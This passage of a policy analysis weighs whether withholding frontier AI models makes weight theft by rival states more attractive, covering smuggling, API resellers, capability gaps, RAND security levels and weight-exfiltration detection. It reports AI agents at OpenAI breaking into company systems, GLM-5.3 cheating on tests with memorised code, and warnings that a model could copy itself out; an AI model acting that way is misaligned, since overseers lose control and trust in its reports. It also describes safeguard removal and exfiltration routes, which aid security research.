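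Smuggling also failed to replace what the controls had cut off. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese factories could not make up the shortfall either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

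Legal sales resumed after President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in late 2025. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in 2024 and 2025. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and demand for AI chips had grown in the meantime, but smugglers had clearly met only part of it.

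Chinese companies could also get around the controls lawfully by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, but the United States restricted this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same rule generally requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because they might be diverted. If closing access to a model raises the return on stealing it, losing rented chips should make smuggled ones more attractive. But the rule also obstructs the main smuggling routes, so it will be hard to attribute a change in smuggling to either measure.

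### American AI services in China

American developers closed their services to China in stages. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. Anthropic did not sell Claude there, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries. Transfer stations do not publish their accounts, so it is hard to say how many customers they gained from either change, but the evidence suggests that a market for getting around the blocks has developed.

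CNAS describes how that market works. Two Chinese open-source programs, One-API and New-API, manage large numbers of account credentials, spread requests across them and bill the customers. Rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, hide where the requests come from. Shops on the Chinese online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu sell the access, and the leading reseller of Claude there has completed over 50,000 transactions. A transaction could be a few hours' use or a large block of tokens, so the figure is better evidence of an established trade than of how much access to Claude its customers obtained.

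The transfer station CloseAI advertises itself as Asia's largest for business customers. It lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so it plans for developers to close some of its accounts. It also claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. All three build their own AI models, so if the claim is true, even companies with a domestic substitute thought the American models worth buying through a reseller.

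Some of the distillation campaigns that American companies have reported also went through the stations. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests from ordinary customers.

Lawsuits have had limited reach. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The case did not involve theft of model weights. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS observes that operators often work where enforcement is uneven and can start again under a new company name.

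The move to transfer stations may even benefit the Chinese state. CloseAI and other large stations send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and Chinese law requires both companies to cooperate with the security services. CNAS concludes that customers' prompts and the models' answers reach organisations answerable to the Communist Party. An account opened directly with an American provider would expose less of that traffic to them.

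### What carries over to a laboratory

These cases support the claim that people and firms look for an illicit source when they lose a lawful one. But the illicit source nearly always depended on someone who still had lawful access. Television programmes were still available on DVD and on the air, and customers outside China could open Claude accounts. Distributors could buy chips in Singapore and Malaysia, so smugglers did not have to steal them from a factory.

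If a developer withholds a model from everyone, resellers have no customers abroad whose copies or accounts they can divert. The cases are therefore a better guide to restricted release, where someone can use a partner's login, as the group that reportedly got into Mythos did. The closest equivalent for a fully withheld model is an insider, who has much more to lose than a seller on Taobao.

The odds of success also differ, which affects how strongly a closure should change behaviour. In the formula for the return on intrusion, a fall in the fallback value raises the return by that fall multiplied by *p*, the chance of success. Someone looking for a popular programme on BitTorrent almost always finds it, so *p* is close to 1 and the return rises by nearly the whole loss. In the invented example, withdrawal lowered the state's fallback value by 40. That would raise the return by 40 if the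 theft were certain to succeed, but by only 4 if it had a one-in-ten chance.

A pirate pays nothing for the file, the buyer of a smuggled chip pays a premium, and a transfer station can treat closed accounts as a business expense. None of them faces anything like the cost and risk borne by a state that breaks in to steal a model. The 11 per cent rise in television piracy may therefore indicate the direction of the effect on attempts to steal models, but it can't be used to predict the size.

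The iTunes customers had to take up piracy when they first used BitTorrent, whereas an intelligence service that already breaks into foreign companies started long ago. In that respect it is more like the households in the film-channel trial, whose habits hardly changed with what was lawfully available. But the service may not yet have a foothold in a particular developer's network. If withdrawing a model persuaded it to gain one, it would probably keep that foothold after the developer restored access. A temporary closure, such as the American order of June 2026 that took Fable 5 off the market, could then have a lasting effect. The small response to NBC's return to iTunes is only weak evidence for this.

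Whether closing a legal channel leaves people with more or less of a good depends partly on how easily the good can be copied. One uploaded episode can serve any number of viewers, so piracy could exceed the sales that NBC had lost. Smugglers have to divert each chip separately, and China ended up with fewer chips than it would have bought. A thief can copy stolen model weights as easily as an episode, but running them takes chips, which can't be copied that way.

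Governments may also respond to a closure by favoring domestic producers, which consumers rarely do. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing itself restricted imports of it, presumably to help Chinese chipmakers, even though Chinese companies had been legally buying billions of dollars' worth. A state that thinks this way about models might respond to losing access by putting more money into its own laboratories, whether or not it also tries to steal.

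## How the size of the capability gap changes the return

A state that loses access to a foreign model and funds its own laboratories will probably match the model eventually. Stealing the model then saves the state time, and how much depends on how far behind it was.

### Two waits

Let *D* be the time until the developer releases the model and *L* the rival's catch-up time. A rival that steals the weights on the day training ends gets the model's abilities at most min(*D*, *L*) sooner, because after the shorter wait it would have had them anyway, from the product or from its own work. If the developer never releases the model, the limit is *L*.

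The numbers in the table are invented. Each month of early possession is worth 10 to the state, and the chance of success (one in ten) and the total cost (5) come from the earlier example. The return is therefore 0.1 × 10 × the months gained, minus 5.

| | *D* (months) | *L* (months) | Months gained | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release planned, rival six months behind | 2 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| Withheld, rival six months behind | no end | 6 | 6 | 1 |
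| Withheld, rival two months behind | no end | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Withholding the model triples the gain from stealing it for a rival that is six months behind. It doesn't change the gain for a rival that is two months behind, which could have built an equal model by the planned release date. With these numbers, an attempt is worthwhile only if the rival would otherwise have to wait more than five months to get an equal model, whether by release or by building its own.

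The gain shrinks if the break-in takes time. If the rival's intelligence service needs three months to reach the weights, the rival gains three months in the second row and nothing in the third, where it has its own model by then.

*D* can end even if the developer never releases the model, because a substitute may appear, as GPT-6.2 Astra did for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a release does not end the wait for abilities the released version refuses to provide. Fable 5 ended the wait for Mythos Preview's general programming skills after two months, but not for its skill at writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system).

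Withholding may also lengthen *L*, since Chinese developers distil products on sale and use them in their own research. Suppose distilling a model would save a rival two months. If the developer withholds the model, the rival's catch-up time rises from six months to eight, and so does the most time that theft can save. The effect is smaller if the developer still sells other models that are nearly as good.

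### Measuring the lag

Analysts estimate *L* by taking the rival's newest model, finding an older model from the leader that did equally well on the same tests, and counting the months between their releases. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

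Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, three days after Kimi. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than Kimi, which came out the same day, so counting closed Chinese models would not have narrowed the gap that month.

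The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks, where it measured how far they could carry an attack alone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

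The American testing centre, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so by CAISI's estimate China lagged less in cyber than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests the opposite, with an overall lag of four months in May and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. The dates, models and tests differ, so a range of four to seven months for *L* is safer than any single number.

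A lag of that size is close to the five-month threshold in the invented example. If the real costs and odds were similar to those in the example, the argument about withholding would apply to some models and not others.

### Did China match Mythos?

Past lags are a poor guide to future ones if the leader has just made an unusually large advance. AISI warned that its count did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

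Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was the strongest Chinese model so far at cyber tasks, but it trailed the best American models badly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into an exploit that let it run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare K3 with roughly what a thief would have, not with what a paying customer would get.

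Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported its results for Reuters, which noted that nobody had independently verified them. Anthropic ran its own comparison with Mythos Preview the following month, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the counts. The table compares the two companies' figures.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
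|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Z.AI | 84.5% | not given | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench score) | Z.AI | 54.4% | not given | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.AI | 130 | not given | 247 |
| Complete exploits (ExploitBench attempts) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | not given |

If Tang meant Mythos Preview, his forecast came true early for one skill, building exploits. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at that skill less than five months after Anthropic announced the older model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". But Mythos 5 was more than two months old by then, and by Z.AI's own figures GLM-5.3 was well behind it at turning flaws into attacks.

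Anthropic wants stronger regulation, which a dangerous free model from China helps to justify, but it also sells closed models and gains nothing commercially from saying that a free one nearly matches them. Z.AI published scores that put its own model behind Mythos 5, and these are credible because the company had no reason to understate its product.

Other tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model finished only three of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the company Irregular, though this was Irregular's best result yet for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code, and it drew on memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers reviewed. A model that remembers the original code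 can spot a planted change without understanding it, so such tests may overstate its skill on private software. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the gap between them and GLM-5.3 is unclear.

Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag is also for GLM-5.3. A lag of that length would put the model, released in August, level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, while Anthropic's comparison used two. That probably explains much of the difference between their results, because a model can match another at one kind of exploit and still trail it in cyber capability overall.

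Z.AI said that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had announced two months earlier, and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. A rival can therefore sometimes add a valuable skill without repeating the most expensive part of training. But Z.AI had also tried to distil cyber skills from American models, and GLM-5.3 might have taken longer if nobody had been selling access to those models.

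If China had stolen Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, it would have gained a two-month head start in general ability, ending when Fable 5 went on sale, and a head start of four to five months in building exploits. The early months would have been the most valuable for hacking, because each repaired vulnerability leaves a thief with less to attack. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

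### A ceiling for every state

GLM-5.3 also shortened the wait for states without a strong laboratory. Russia or Iran might need years to build a model like Mythos Preview, but once Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights, either could download something close. As long as Chinese companies publish their best models, the open-weight lag caps *L* for every state with the chips to run them, so stealing an American model of similar ability gains those states no more time than that lag.

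That cap is weakening. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.AI launched GLM-5.4 for paying subscribers without publishing the weights or naming a date for their release. The company says it will publish them after it finishes strengthening the model's safety. It made a similar promise for GLM-5.3 and published those weights about two weeks after the announcement, although it required very large providers to pass a security review. Ding and Anderson found that Alibaba has also held back the files for its newest flagship. If this continues, states that rely on downloads will wait longer, and stealing either American or Chinese models will be worth more to them.

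### What the published gap leaves out

Published figures for the lag leave out unreleased models, which matter most to the argument. Epoch AI's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, without a score.

The gap between the two sides' best models, including unreleased ones, equals the published lag, plus the time by which the leader's internal models are ahead of its products, minus the same figure for the rival. Suppose the published lag is four months, the leader keeps new models internal for three months and the rival for one. The gap that matters to a thief is then six months. Covino and Delaney's concern about unreleased systems depends on the leader's internal models being far ahead of its products. But Chinese companies have internal models too, and Z.AI published no benchmark results when it launched GLM-5.4, so outsiders cannot measure the rival's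 side well either.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader now is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A thief who wants Fable's abilities would want to know how long open models will take to gain the next nine points, and the 3.4-month lag does not show that. If the leader has just made a large jump, the true *L* is probably longer than the average lag suggests.

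Tests of general ability may miss the skills a government wants. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. A ministry that wanted programming help would gain little by stealing Fable 5, but a hacking unit would see a much wider gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

### When a stolen model speeds up research

So far each extra month of gap has added one month to the gain. A model that speeds up AI research would add more, because the thief could use it to build better models. Banerjee thinks stealing the hypothetical OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Banerjee adds that stealing the model before release might be worth less if it gave no such help.

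Stealing the withheld model puts a rival about *s* × *L* months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, where *L* is the number of months the rival would need to match the model on its own and *s* is how many times faster the model makes its research. The rival starts at the model's level and, in the *L* months it would have spent catching up, does *s* × *L* months' worth of research. A rival six months behind gains six months if the model does not speed up research, and 30 months if it makes research five times as fast. A rival only two months behind gains ten months from a fivefold speed-up, which is more than a rival six months behind gains from a model that does not speed up research. Withholding a model that speeds up research could therefore tempt even a close rival to steal it.

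This is an upper limit because it assumes that the thief has as many chips as the owner and can build on the stolen model without the methods that produced it. The stolen model should also be compared with models the rival can rent. If a rentable model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the withheld model makes it twice as fast, theft speeds up the rival's research by a factor of about 1.3, not two.

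A fivefold speed-up is also hard to reach, because it requires automating 80 per cent of the work. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so automating half of it only doubles the speed. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that AI generated over a quarter of Google's new code. Even if that had saved a quarter of all the researchers' time, they would have worked only a third faster. The share of code written by models has risen since then, but a developer whose models wrote 80 per cent of its code would reach a fivefold speed-up only if its researchers did nothing but write code. They also choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results.

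Saving labour is different from saving time, as a September 2026 test shows. Anthropic's researchers had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws into a working exploit for Chrome, which Kumari reports took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work. A researcher could supervise many such jobs at once, but could not have finished this one in 20 minutes. In AI research, the long wait is often for a training run, and a stolen model does not make the thief's chips faster. It could help by choosing better experiments or making each one use less compute, and how much a model can do that is the main uncertainty in Banerjee's case.

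If the speed-up is real, it also widens the gap for rivals that have not stolen the model. If a leader does five months of ordinary research every month while a rival works at the old pace, the rival's *L* for the leader's next model grows by about four months each month. Companies also have a stronger reason to keep such models to themselves, as AI Frontiers argues. Both effects raise the return on theft.

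### When the gap is too wide to use

A very large gap could also make a stolen model less useful, because the thief may not know how to exploit it. Military history offers some support. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have grown so complex that imitating them now takes skills and industrial experience that rivals cannot easily copy. They point out that Imperial Germany imitated Britain's new battleships before the First World War, while China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive espionage.

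A thief probably needs less of this experience to use stolen weights than to copy an aircraft. A thief with plans for a fighter must still manufacture it, with the right alloys, engines and coatings. Weights are the finished product, and a copy performs as well as the original on suitable chips. Outsiders routinely run and modify other companies' weights. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, Xataka reports. Anthropic's researchers, who had no part in building GLM-5.3, altered it so that it refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari says the altered model still did most of its normal tasks.

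However, Z.AI had prepared GLM-5.3 for others to run. A stolen model may come without instructions, and the software for running it may work only on the developer's machines. An experienced Chinese laboratory could probably solve these problems, but a ministry in a country with no AI industry might struggle.

Know-how matters much more for improving a model than for running it. The Gillis' argument applies more directly to improvement, because the weights do not contain the methods used to produce them. Banerjee thinks that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's methods too. But written methods leave out some of what engineers learn by doing, so a laboratory that already trains strong models would get far more from stolen methods than a beginner would.

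Computing power is the other limit. Tom's Hardware says that running GLM-5.3 without its safeguards at a workable level would take enormous computing power. That is true for a lone criminal, but a state needs only dozens of chips to support a small team of hackers. Z.AI has also offered some evidence that Chinese chips can serve a large public. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3-Flash processed about 23 trillion tokens in six days, all on Chinese chips. But Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion weights at a time, so it needs far less computing power per token than a large frontier model.

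A shortage of chips mostly makes the return level off as the gap grows. A thief that can run only a few copies of a better model still has a better model than before, unless it is too large for the thief to run at all. The return could fall, however, because a larger gap makes a stolen model harder to pass off as the thief's own work. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind the frontier could present a model derived from stolen weights as its own progress, but a state that was years behind could not do so without raising suspicion. It would have to keep the model secret or accept a higher risk of exposure, *F* in the formula for the return.

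A state short of chips must also choose between a few runs of a strong model and many runs of a weak one. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. Prices are only a rough guide to computing power, but by that measure the state could run V4-Pro about 70 times for each run of a stolen Opus. For work that V4-Pro can do, the state has little reason to steal a stronger model. Repetition helps much less if the weaker model lacks the skill altogether, as Kimi K3 seemed to when it failed to run its own code through any of the 41 Chrome flaws.

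## How withholding changes the odds of theft and what the rival ends up with

The invented examples mostly use a one-in-ten chance of successful theft, whether or not the model is on sale. Withholding a model probably changes that chance. A model with no customers sits on fewer machines and sends less data to the outside world, which makes it harder to steal. But the developer's staff still use it, and a rival that wants it more will try harder to get it.

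### Fewer copies and less traffic

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations run by another organisation. Withholding removes the last two, so the developer no longer needs to copy the weights to all the data centres that serve customers, and no partner holds a copy.

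Copies of models shared with partners have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave researchers its LLaMA language model on request, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a model that was leading at the time leaked irreversibly.

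A busy public service also gives a thief cover. An intruder who controls a server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in the stream of ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how to catch this. The time such a leak takes is roughly

*T* = *S* / (*B* × *f*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *B* is the data the service sends out each day, and *f* is the share of that data the intruder can use without detection. If nobody checks, a one-terabyte model could leave in about a day through a service that sends out a terabyte daily. Their method uses separate, isolated machines to test whether each answer is one the model would really have produced. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights it cut the usable share to under 0.5 per cent, which stretches the leak to more than 200 days.

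A rival six and a half months behind could build an equal model in about that time, so a leak this slow would gain it almost nothing. Withholding also slows the leak because it reduces *B*. If internal use sends out a hundredth as much data as the public service would have, the same leak takes 100 days even without a detector. These figures cover only one route for theft. Rinberg and colleagues also mention stolen backups and compromised development systems, which don't depend on customer traffic.

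Withholding a model also allows stronger protection, because a developer with no customers to serve can keep every copy of the weights on an isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet defend a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Under its strictest security benchmark, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers.

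### What stays exposed inside the company

Withholding does not change the other three settings, all of which involve people. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the study, estimated the risk from insiders in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98 per cent sure that each one will not steal them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of a leak.

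The result depends heavily on the assumed 98 per cent reliability. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent with 50 people, and it takes 1,000 people to reach 63 per cent. The calculation also assumes that everyone willing to steal the weights succeeds. Real employees are probably much more reliable than those in Nevo's example, or leaks would be common, but the chance of a leak still rises with the number of people who have access.

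The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people who can read a model's weights. Some thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people could read them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A developer can partly avoid this dispute by letting staff use the model through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. What matters then is how many people can still read the weights, and taking the model off the market does not reduce that number. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers have sometimes kept weights on researchers' own laptops.

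AI agents add to the risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) warns that a model in internal use could become an insider threat, for instance by copying itself out of the company's systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the company's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

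Developers also keep variants of released models that they never intend to sell. Some have no safeguards, so that safety researchers can see what the model does without them. Others have extra training in dangerous skills, to show how dangerous a criminal could make the model. A hacking unit would prefer such a variant to the public product, so a developer that sells all its other models can still be a tempting target.

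Withholding access protects methods even less than it protects weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know a complete method. At the highest security levels, this means isolated facilities and limits on travel, remote work and communication, which most researchers would dislike.

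### RAND's levels of attack and defence

RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It gave developers and governments a common scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the class with the same number. The study drew on interviews with 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
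|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks beyond a password, records of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, regular outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
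| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight layers |

The study listed 38 ways to attack, in nine categories. Some are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, and defeating or bypassing access controls. Others are supply-chain attacks, physical entry, recruitment of insiders, and methods for reaching data on closed networks. The last category is specific to AI and includes distillation, which withholding access does stop. A developer that defends against one category is still exposed to the others, and a thief can take the weights from one neglected copy even if the rest are well protected.

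RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. The experts agreed closely on the lower levels but much less on the upper ones. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Where the laboratories stand

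Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review from August 2025, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, and found it doubtful that the company was on track. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only planned to reach that level for AI that could fully automate AI research.

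*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in June 2026, meaning they were not equipped to stop a determined state. It reported that Anthropic had some measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how much data can leave its network. It also listed security lapses at two companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview and, separately, the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

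Attackers have also become faster. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit for it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. This raises the danger to both released and withheld models. A first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, but it can protect models only once developers build the defences it describes.

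In December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights. The best-known incidents since then exposed access to a model (as with Mythos), business data or source code, but none is known to have exposed weights.

This record is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. Victims can also take a long time to notice a breach. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to Russian intelligence, hackers had about 14 months of undetected access to more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft and several American government departments. This record can't establish whether the chance of stealing a frontier model is closer to 5 per cent or 50.

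### A bigger prize draws more effort

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, observe that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and so more likely to attract theft. Withholding access should strengthen this effect because it increases what a rival gains from theft, and the spy in Chen and colleagues' model tries harder when the gain is larger.

A simple cost rule shows how much the chance of a successful theft might rise. Suppose that an operation with a chance *μ* of success costs 400*μ*², so each point of probability costs more than the last. A state that would gain *G* from success does best by choosing *μ* = *G* / 800. In the invented example, the gain from theft is 40 while the model is on sale and 80 once the developer withdraws it, so the chance the state aims for rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

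The increase might come in jumps. RAND's fourth class covers operations that leading states can mount more than 100 times a year, while the fifth covers the handful that the most capable states give top priority. Withdrawing access matters most if it moves theft of the model from the fourth class to the fifth, because the developer then faces tools and people that it has never had to resist. If stealing the model was already a top priority, the state has little more effort to add.

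Governments can lower the return on intrusion through deterrence, which raises the expected cost of exposure in the formula. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority, partly because no company can match a state alone. Deterrence works poorly if the victim cannot prove who was responsible.

### What the rival ends up with

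In this example, withholding the model doubles the chance of theft but cuts the rival's expected value by more than half. While the model is on sale, the rival gets 60 of its 100 points of value without stealing anything and has a 5 per cent chance of gaining the other 40 through theft, so its expected value is 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 62. Once the developer withholds the model, the rival keeps 20 points and has a 10 per cent chance of gaining the other 80 through theft, so its expected value is 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28.

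For the rival to end up with more than 62, its chance of stealing the withheld model would have to exceed 42/80, or 52.5 per cent. The threshold moves with the security of the model on sale. If *p* is the chance of theft before withdrawal and *q* the chance after it, the rival ends up with more when

20 + 80*q* > 60 + 40*p*, or *q* > 0.5 + 0.5*p*

Weak security is therefore not a decisive argument against withholding, because it makes both models easier to steal. At *p* = 0.4, *q* would have to exceed 0.7 for withholding to leave the rival with more. Under the cost rule above, the two policies leave the rival with the same amount, about 73, only if break-in costs are so low that the state has a one-in-three chance while the model is on sale and a two-in-three chance afterwards. If the laboratories are at SL3, a state that makes the theft a top priority could conceivably have such odds, but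 they are hard to reconcile with the cautious behaviour of a state that has only a 5 per cent chance.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that withdrawal helps the rival. The rival could have mounted any operation before the withdrawal that it could mount afterward, with the same prize for success and a better fallback if it failed. So unless withdrawal makes the model easier to steal, a rival that judges its options correctly is no better off after counting its own costs. It can still end up with more capability, because a state that was content to rent access may now spend heavily on stealing the model, and the victim gains nothing from that spending.

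### When the danger lies in the weights alone

The comparison changes if the harm comes only from something that access and distillation do not provide. The clearest example is a model's help with attacks or weapons once nobody can monitor it or enforce its safeguards. The 60 points of value the rival gets from the product are then harmless, and only theft matters. In the invented example, the chance of theft is 5 per cent if the model is on sale and 10 per cent if it is withheld, so withholding doubles the danger.

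Nevo's main concern is of this type. He said that if a model could help someone do "something terrible", he would not be comforted by its developer having a better one a few months later.

Most models present both dangers. Suppose that the rival's ordinary gains hurt the developer's country point for point, and that a theft also causes an extra harm *H* that legitimate access cannot. The expected loss is 62 + 0.05*H* with the model on sale and 28 + 0.1*H* with the model withheld. Keeping the model on sale is therefore safer only if *H* exceeds 680, nearly seven times the model's whole ordinary value. Someone who fears a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid might well accept a number that large, but someone who mainly fears lost markets would not.

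Two further points count against the reversal. First, Anthropic's experiments suggest that distilled models can also acquire some dangerous abilities, in which case a rival could gain part of the danger by distilling the released product. Second, withholding reduces the model's exposure to theft. If having fewer copies and less traffic halves the odds that a given effort succeeds, the chance of stealing the withheld model falls back to 5 per cent, and withholding is then no worse on the narrow measure and better on the broad one. Whether the odds halve depends on how the developer uses the model internally. They could easily halve for a model on an isolated network whose weights only a few dozen people can read, but might not for one that is connected to the internet and used by thousands of agents all day.

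### Zuckerberg's claim that rivals will steal closed models anyway

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended publishing the weights of its Llama models partly by arguing that closing them would not keep them from China. He said that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that a model would fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from able to prevent its theft. He thought that if all the best models were closed, a few large companies and hostile states would have them, while start-ups and universities would not.

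The estimates of SL3 security support Zuckerberg's view of the companies. His point that a model fits on a thumb drive is less persuasive. A large drive can hold a leading model, but RAND had argued two months earlier that unauthorised copying is easier to monitor and prevent when weights run to terabytes, provided that the developer limits who can read them and how fast they can be transferred out. RAND's remedy is better security, and Zuckerberg's conclusion follows only if developers cannot achieve it.

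He also compares a theft that is only likely with publication, which is certain to give the rival the model. In the invented example, publishing the weights gives the rival all 100 points. If *q* is the chance of theft, withholding them denies the rival 80 × (1 − *q*) points on average, which is 72 points when that chance is 10 per cent and 8 when it is 90. Publication also reaches people who could never have broken into a laboratory, including criminals and states without skilled hackers. It gives the rival every version, while a thief has to succeed again each time the developer improves the model.

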